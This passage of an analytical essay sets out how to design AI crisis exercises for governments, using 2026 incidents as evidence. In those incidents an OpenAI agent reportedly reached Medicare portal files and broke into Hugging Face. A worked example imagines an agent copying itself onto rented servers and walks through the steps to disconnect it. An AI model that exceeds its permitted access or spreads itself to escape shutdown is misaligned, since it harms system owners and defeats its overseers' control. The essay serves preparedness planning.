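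If these anonymous accounts are right, the developer learned what its own system had done after law enforcement did. In Robot Insurgency, investigators needed only a week to blame uncontrolled AI agents for a worldwide attack. A catastrophe that killed people would attract many more investigators than an intrusion at one company, so a week is conceivable. But the exercise left out a situation that the Hugging Face case makes realistic, in which the government asks the developer what happened and the developer does not know.

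The Medicare breach happened a month before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI recorded it later. The events of July may have prompted the company to review its earlier runs, although Information Age gives no reason for the review.

Altman was in Washington in the last week of July, urging officials to allow a quick release of the model that had just broken into Hugging Face. A government may need a company's help to understand an incident while the company is asking it for a favor. Britain's High Priority Lane for protective equipment grew out of similar pressure. Neither Crimson Contagion nor Robot Insurgency had anyone lobbying the players.

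### From "hoax" to task force in three weeks

American policy on AI risk changed faster in 2026 than most exercise scenarios would allow. On September 8, Anthropic researchers warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and put the odds in double digits. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) explained that governments had done so little partly because slowing American companies might hand China an advantage. On September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

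The Australian disclosure of September 23 fell between the two announcements, but the dates alone cannot establish that it prompted the second, because a president hears from advisers, companies, donors and pollsters every day. Trump still did not support strict laws. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The president's advisers faced a problem that RAND's players did not. An adviser who proposed preparing for rogue AI on September 15 would have contradicted what the president had said in public the day before. By October 5, the same proposal would have suited the president's new project. The evidence about AI had barely changed between those dates, but mentioning it had become less politically risky.

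The exercises since 2024 allow for neither the president's dismissiveness nor his willingness to listen. A scenario with a president who was always dismissive would have been wrong by early October, as would one with a president who always listened. Trump's handling of COVID-19 had shifted in much the same way, from reassurance to an emergency declaration and then back to disputes with his own health officials.

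### How much a few incidents can prove

Some basic facts of the Medicare incident are still in dispute. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived versions of the website suggested the agent may not have had to get around any barrier. It quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying it was unclear whether this was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". OpenAI said only that its models had taken actions the company did not intend, and neither side had published the agent's activity logs.

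The documents released in November weaken these doubts, because they show that OpenAI had reported a weakness in the site by email and that the agency's staff then confirmed it. They don't settle how much the agent or the company was to blame. If the weakness in the site was partly to blame, the Australian government's case looks weaker, and Albanese reacted strongly to something his own officials could have prevented. An exercise with realistic leaders would have to include some who overstate a danger as well as some who play it down.

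Whether or not the agent's access counts as a "hack", OpenAI knew by August 12 that the agent had reached files it should not have, and a Services Australia employee first read about the incident on September 11.

The sample is also very small and skewed. Both breaches involved one company, and other developers may monitor their agents better or report sooner. The detailed record comes from one government, whose staff had to release their emails, while the account of the Hugging Face breach depends on unnamed sources. Outsiders can study only the incidents that someone has found and disclosed. Intrusions that nobody noticed are missing from the data, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it is.

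The stakes were also low. Nobody died, and officials who took nine days to handle a minor leak might handle a blackout within minutes. Neither these incidents nor COVID-19 can settle whether higher stakes would make officials act faster. Thousands of deaths abroad did not make the British government hurry in February 2020, but a slow epidemic needs a different kind of attention from a sudden cyberattack, and governments tend to respond better to sudden emergencies.

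A single case can still refute an assumption that something never happens. In RAND's exercise, players received a confirmed explanation after a week, and no one had to decide whether to pass on an email. The Medicare case shows that a developer can take nearly three months to tell a government what its agent did, and that a competent agency can then take another nine days to tell its leaders. Including such delays in an exercise is therefore realistic, but estimating how long they usually last, or how often companies say nothing, would require many more incidents and access to the companies' own records.

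## Designing AI crisis exercises with realistic officials

An AI crisis exercise can assume that officials cooperate if it only tests whether a plan could work. To test whether a government would carry the plan out, the organizers have to write in the reluctance, delays and misdirected emails. Wargame designers and researchers have already tried most of the techniques for doing this, usually in games about war, and each takes time, money or goodwill.

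### Giving each role something to lose

A role brief normally names a player's office and its powers. To make the role more realistic, an organizer can go through the public record of people who have held that office and note what they promised, who could remove them, and which agencies competed with them for money or credit. Someone who has worked in such an office should then correct the brief.

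Suppose an AI agent built by a domestic company has got into a hospital network. The digital minister's brief might contain these facts, which the other players do not see:

- Last spring she announced a large grant to the company that built the agent.
- She won her seat by 900 votes, and the company is a big employer in her district.
- The interior ministry wants to take over AI security, and a public failure would help it do so.
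- She has read one page about the incident and has another meeting in 20 minutes.

The player has to weigh the danger to patients against the danger to the minister's career. With no instruction to hide the incident, the player may well decide to go public at once.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) shows how an AI player can misrepresent a leader when its brief covers only the institution. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which 15 NATO defense attachés and other senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. The instructions gave Vladimir Putin's government the greatest weight in Russian decisions but did not describe his appetite for risk or his style in a crisis. Experts on Russia found the resulting behavior too logical and measured. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader that covers his risk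 tolerance, his personal triggers and the point at which he would overreact. A human player might have filled some of these gaps from memory, though probably only for a leader as famous as Putin.

Elections belong in the brief too. Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Willingness was highest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in highly competitive districts. The last finding is a reason to mention the minister's 900 votes. The experiments did not involve emergencies, so they support including electoral motives but do not show how strong those motives would be in a crisis.

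To give each agency its own interests, organizers can borrow from Intelligence Rising, the game about rival governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a later version gave each team its own conditions for winning and added conditions under which everybody loses. In the hospital scenario, the interior ministry could gain if the digital minister were embarrassed, but both would lose if the hospital had to turn patients away.

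Good briefs take hours of research, and a leaked one could embarrass the organizers, because readers would try to guess whom it described.

### Who should play

Serving staff know things that no written role can contain. For example, nobody could have written the rival HHS and FEMA briefings of Crimson Contagion into a role beforehand. But ministers and agency heads are hard to recruit, so it matters whether they decide differently from players who are easier to recruit.

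Senior officials can be more careful than their popular image suggests. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war. The players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

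The effects of players' backgrounds are hard to separate from those of the game's design, however. At RAND in the early 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists ran rival games about nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, attributes the difference mainly to the social scientists' game being more realistic and engaging the players' emotions. If that is right, a vivid scenario may improve an exercise as much as distinguished participants do.

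The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies in which researchers ran the same survey experiment on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers, and on ordinary people. In each study, the researchers randomly varied some detail of a question and measured how much the answers changed. The variation affected the two groups differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12 percent), after correcting for the number of comparisons. An organizer could conclude from this that ordinary volunteers can stand in for officials in a crisis exercise.

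Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, found that the result survived many tests, but also that most of the changes had little effect on either group. After they excluded 23 comparisons that were placebos, nonpolitical or otherwise unsuitable, 139 remained. Ordinary people reacted detectably in 28 of these and elites in 30. The similarity between the groups is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups that both ignore a change will look alike.

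Elites reacted in 30 cases, and in 63 percent of those their reaction differed from the public's. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting cases in which one group reacted strongly also tends to select cases in which the groups differ. Guntermann and Lenz found a closer match in the answers given before researchers changed anything, where elites' and ordinary people's choices correlated at 0.87.

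These studies measure what people choose once they have the facts, but not who would have received the facts or whom that person would have told. Mixed groups of players are therefore adequate for many questions about choices, but studying routines requires the staff who follow them.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) shows what groups with mixed experience can contribute. Its wargame had 580 players, just over half of whom had 15 or more years of professional experience. They formed 115 teams, each acting as a cabinet in a confrontation between nuclear powers. Every team received the same story, but some had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some had a weakness in their own system, some had both, and some had neither. In the more violent of the two scenarios, 21 percent of teams with only the cyberweapon used nuclear weapons,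 as did 11 percent of teams with both. No team without the cyberweapon did. Confidence in the cyberweapon apparently made teams more likely to use nuclear weapons than fear about their own system did.

An AI exercise could use the same method by telling half of the teams that their government had funded the developer and comparing how soon each half told the public. Schneider and colleagues needed two years and players in 11 locations, and they gave the teams no opponent or adjudication so that the games would be comparable. Most organizers can run only a few games.

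Senior players bring problems of their own. Department heads and other decision-makers played in a COVID-19 lockdown exercise in New Taipei City. According to *A COVID-19 Lockdown Tabletop Exercise in New Taipei City, Taiwan*, the formal session was short, so the organizers let them discuss the scenarios and reach a preliminary consensus beforehand. This meant the scenarios no longer came as a surprise. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, warns that senior people who once knew a lot about wargames lose that expertise during years of managing organizations. Organizers should be wary of letting a minister's office rewrite the design.

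When ministers cannot attend an exercise, their private secretaries, press officers and former chiefs of staff may be better substitutes than former ministers. These staff have seen which papers the minister reads and which calls get through, although loyalty may keep them from portraying these habits in front of strangers.

### Late, wrong and missing information

Organizers can keep the players from all learning the same facts at once by writing a full timeline of what actually happens in the scenario, then deciding who would learn of each event first, in what form and how long after it happened. They send each message only to that person. One or two messages should be wrong, and one important fact should go only to a player who has a reason to withhold it. At the end, the organizers show everyone the full timeline.

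Intelligence Rising already has some of these features. Teams can keep actions secret, and they commit to their moves each turn without knowing what the other teams are doing. They can also take only two policy actions per turn, which makes attention scarce.

A limit on actions would also help an AI exercise by offsetting players' eagerness to act. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that games give players a strong bias toward action that real life does not. People who have given up a morning to respond to a crisis want to respond. A minister who has two actions per turn and also faces a budget dispute, a rail strike and a scandal about a colleague could easily make the mistake of ignoring the odd message from a software company.

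Separate messages require more staff, since somebody has to track who knows what. The vital fact may also never come out, leaving the session to end in confusion, so the organizers should set a time by which they will reveal it if no participant has.

### Orders that may fail

Instead of treating every announced order as done, an organizer can agree on the odds of success beforehand and roll dice for the result.

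*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is a precedent for exercises in which orders go wrong. It simulated a nuclear crisis with language models playing rival leaders, and the program occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorized action. Only the leader whose order had misfired knew it was an accident. In an exercise about government, however, the person who gave the order should often be the last to know that it went wrong, as when FDA officials wrongly assumed in February 2020 that dozens of laboratories were testing.

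Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used a blunter method in *Human vs. Machine*. Players advised the American president on how to use a new AI weapon during a confrontation near Taiwan. In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

For a worked example, imagine that an AI agent has copied itself onto servers rented from several hosting companies. Stopping it takes five steps:

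1. Detection: the developer's staff notice what the agent has done.
2. Reporting: they tell the government, and the message reaches the minister.
3. Decision: the minister orders the hosting companies to disconnect the servers.
4. Execution: officials send a lawful order to the right companies.
5. Compliance: the companies disconnect the servers.

If each of the five steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will work only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The response will break down somewhere in about two cases out of three, even though everyone involved is fairly reliable.

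A facilitator can roll a ten-sided die for each step and count 1 to 8 as success. If the first two rolls are 4 and 9, the developer's staff notice the agent, but their report goes to a public inbox. The player acting as minister hears nothing and keeps working on the rail strike until a journalist calls. The failed roll leads to a new scene in which the minister has to explain the silence.

Players should be able to improve their odds by preparing. For example, a minister who met the hosting companies last month might succeed on 1 to 9 at the compliance step. Players then see the value of preparation and have a reason to think about it in advance.

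The 33 percent figure depends on the assumption that the steps are independent, which is doubtful in a real government. Suppose that in two incidents out of three, officials are alert and each step works 95 percent of the time. In the third, another emergency has taken the best staff, and each step works only half the time. Each step still works 80 percent of the time on average, but the chance that all five work is now

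(2/3 × 0.95⁵) + (1/3 × 0.5⁵) = 0.53.

The table compares this with other assumptions.

| Chance that each step works | All five steps work | Three or more steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, independent | 17% | 16% |
| 80%, independent | 33% | 6% |
| 90%, independent | 59% | 1% |
| 80% on average, with failures linked by distraction | 53% | 17% |
| 95% for four steps and 30% for compliance, independent | 24% | 1% |

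When failures share a cause, they occur together more often, so both a perfect response and a general collapse become more likely. A facilitator who rolls dice for each step independently will therefore produce too many responses with a single failure and too few disasters. To account for the shared cause, the facilitator can first roll to see whether the government is distracted, then roll for each step using the odds for that case.

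Other links between steps lower the odds that the whole response succeeds. For example, if one good team can cover only some of the steps, the others have to do without it. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five steps fails each time, in rotation, so the response never succeeds even though each step works 80 percent of the time. If all five steps always succeed or fail together, the response succeeds 80 percent of the time. Five steps that each work 80 percent of the time can therefore produce an overall success rate anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

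The percentages are also unreliable because there have been too few AI incidents to estimate them from. The number of steps is arbitrary, and splitting reporting into two steps (developer to agency, agency to minister) at 80 percent each lowers the overall chance of success from 33 to 26 percent. Judging success also requires a deadline. In the Medicare breach, the news eventually reached the prime minister's office, so whether reporting worked depends on whether 92 days was soon enough.

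The organizers should therefore run the scenario with several sets of odds and keep only the lessons that hold under all of them. With the odds in the last row of the table, perfecting the first four steps would raise the chance of success only from 24 to 30 percent, while raising the hosting companies' compliance to 80 percent would bring it to 65 percent. A team that learned this could focus on those companies, provided that people who know them agree that compliance is the weak step.

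### Starting early and coming back later

AI exercises tend to open after the damage is obvious, as RAND's Robot Insurgency did. Wolfe's wargame began more ambiguously, with a Russian drilling platform anchored under warship escort in waters where Norway has economic rights. NATO's representatives had to work out whether the platform was civilian infrastructure, commerce or a military encroachment.

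An AI exercise could open with a pile of papers that contains several oddities, including a hospital's unexpectedly large computing bill. Only one of the oddities becomes the crisis. This works best if the invitation does not mention AI, because players who expect an AI crisis will spot it right away. Not much will seem to happen for the first hour or so, which some busy players will resent.

Organizers can run an exercise past its expected end by skipping ahead. Schneider and colleagues gave each team a second, more serious scenario with a new briefing and told the players that it did not depend on their earlier choices. Skipping saves time, but players don't have to face the consequences of their choices or defend them. An AI exercise could carry each player's public statements over into the next scenario, since these are easy to record.

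A later session, set months afterwards in the scenario, might involve a lawsuit from the hospital, a second incident at another developer and a new law that nobody has the staff to enforce. One player should also leave, and the replacement should get only the handover notes. The main difficulty is getting the same people back, but a one-hour call may be enough.

### Testing the reporting line and fixing it

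Staff can test a reporting line with a drill, an exercise in a single task. According to *PIPDeploy*, an account of a game about vaccine planning, WHO's manual for exercise planners recommends a program of tabletops, drills, functional exercises and field exercises that increase in difficulty, each building on the one before.

A drill for AI incidents could consist of one message. The heads of a developer and a government agency agree on a week but do not tell their staff the day. Someone in the developer's security team reports an invented incident, marked as an exercise, to whichever government address they would use in a real one. Everyone who receives the message passes it on as usual, and an observer records when each person receives it, until it reaches the minister's office. A second drill on a Friday evening would test how reports are handled over a weekend.

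This drill takes a few hours of staff time, far less than a four-day functional exercise. Its main weakness is that the message is labeled as an exercise, so staff may hurry because they know somebody is watching, or leave it until Monday because it isn't real. Without the label, a drill could start a real alarm, so organizers have to accept some distortion and keep a person on hand who can stop the drill.

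Each finding then needs an owner, who should be a person with the staff and authority to act on it. *PIPDeploy* describes preparedness as a cycle that runs from planning through exercises and evaluation to corrective action, and after Exercise Alice the British government stopped before the last stage. After Exercise Cygnus, assigning each lesson to a department did not ensure that the lessons were carried out either. Before leaving, the players might agree on something like this: "By March 1, the agency's head of cybersecurity will set up an address that somebody watches day and night, and give it to the largest developers. The AI safety institute will test it in April."

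The April test matters most because it repeats the drill to check whether the repair worked. Owners will object that they have no budget for the work, and some will press the evaluators to soften findings they would have to act on. It is better to have that argument while the players are still present than to find out three years later that a board has stopped meeting.

### Language models as players

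Organizers who cannot get ministers to take part may want to have a language model play them. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency preparedness, one policymaker complained that tabletop exercises already deal with "a kind of blank human". A model could, in principle, play the same minister hundreds of times with different motives, and it would be available for the whole exercise.

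So far, language models have been rather poor substitutes for human players. Lamparth and colleagues ran their Taiwan wargame with 214 national security experts and had three OpenAI models simulate teams of such experts. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched people on only 10 and 9. The simulated discussions showed a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious defect if designers want to use models to portray difficult officials.

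Newer models' choices in crisis games match people's to some extent, but less so as a game goes on. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of American graduate students in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases. In the second round, after the first results were known, the figure fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Agreement was highest in a wildfire scenario and lowest in one about rivalry in the Arctic. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. Students are not officials, though, and two groups of students might not have agreed with each other much more often.

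Models also vary too little from one run to the next, and in the wrong ways. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that model agents in decision tasks converged on rational, profit-maximizing choices, which varied less than people's choices do. Giving the agents examples of human behavior made them more lifelike, but they still did not show the full human range. Yet *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. An organizer could easily mistake this instability for the variety of real officials.

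A game's set-up can matter more than the choice of model. In Payne's 21 simulated nuclear crises, three models never made a concession or withdrew. One of them, GPT-5.2, won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one. League and Dawson expected similar aggression when they ran their own game about two nuclear powers with a border dispute, but the models kept finding ways out of the conflict. When they gave one side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

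Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, blame the text that models learn from, in which strategists have written much more about coercion than about backing down. League and Dawson instead suspect the objectives set in the game. They admit that a few runs cannot settle the question, especially since their models wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu. Their result is also a reason to write role briefs carefully, since a player told to "protect the minister at all costs" may conceal information because of that instruction.

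Most of this research concerns war, and developers have since released stronger models that may imitate people better. League and Dawson reasonably argue that organizers should judge a model against human play rather than perfection, because human players are erratic too. An organizer can run the scenario a few times with people, give the model the same briefs, and compare when the people and the model tell the public.

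For now, models are probably more useful in supporting roles than in central ones. They can write the several hundred emails among which participants must find the important one, or play a hosting company's lawyers. Participants in Wolfe's wargame noticed that the model's fast replies kept them under constant pressure, which a small human staff would struggle to do. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* reports that simulations helped where policymakers could observe normal conditions and adjust concrete things such as staffing, routing or communication. That describes the path of a report through an agency much better than it describes a minister's decision.

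### Objections to flawed officials

Players may complain that a scripted failure takes away their choice, and that would be a fair criticism of Lamparth's wargame, in which the president ignored every team's advice. Organizers can script pressures and odds instead of outcomes, and let good preparation improve the odds, as in the example of the hosting companies. Evaluators should then record decisions separately from results, because luck can make a sensible order fail or a foolish one succeed. The foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* praises wargames as a "safe-to-fail" environment, but players will believe that only if evaluators don't grade them on the results of dice rolls.

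Caricature is harder to avoid. A minister who sees a vain and stupid minister in the scenario will probably not come back, and reaching ministers is one of the main reasons for holding an exercise. Players in Intelligence Rising struggled to portray a president from the other party, so even well-meaning players may caricature a role. It helps to invent the officeholder and describe interests rather than defects. Any politician would recognize the position of a minister with a narrow majority and a grant to defend. This approach loses some accuracy, because real leaders have tempers and obsessions, and the experts on Russia wanted more of that kind of detail. Organizers may have to save personality profiles for foreign adversaries and for closed sessions with staff.

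Players will give up if every message is late and every order fails, a risk Jennifer Nuzzo has warned about in pandemic exercises. A first session could set the odds of success at 95 percent and include a cooperative minister. Later sessions could lower the odds and add the grant, the rival ministry and the journalist. The same people would have to return several times, which few organizers have managed with senior officials.

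Players and organizers also copy the last crisis, as Eric Toner saw players do with COVID-19 at the 2022 Brussels exercise. Experts told Stern that the next pandemic could be far deadlier, mainly sicken children, or cause neurological symptoms. Players in AI exercises will probably now think of the Medicare breach, so organizers could change its main features in turn. The developer might be domestic, the harm might build up slowly, or the model might be open-weight, with no company to call. Role briefs can also become outdated, as President Trump's change of tone on AI risk showed.

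Officials do not always fail, as the fast vaccine programs of 2020 showed, so an exercise that assumes they do is as unrealistic as one that assumes they always cooperate. Self-interest can also make officials behave better, as concern for their reputations did in the wargames Pauly studied. If every order in an exercise fails, players may conclude that giving orders is pointless, and planners who read the exercise report may spend money on bypassing officials who would have done their jobs.

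Organizers can guard against this when they set the odds. On a roll of 1, for example, a step could go better than anyone asked. A hosting company might disconnect the servers and send its logs before the minister's order arrives. Organizers can also run the same scenario twice, once with cooperative officials and once with realistic ones. If the response fails both times, the plan needs rewriting. If it fails only the second time, the players can look for where the two runs diverged and ask what would have persuaded the official involved to act.
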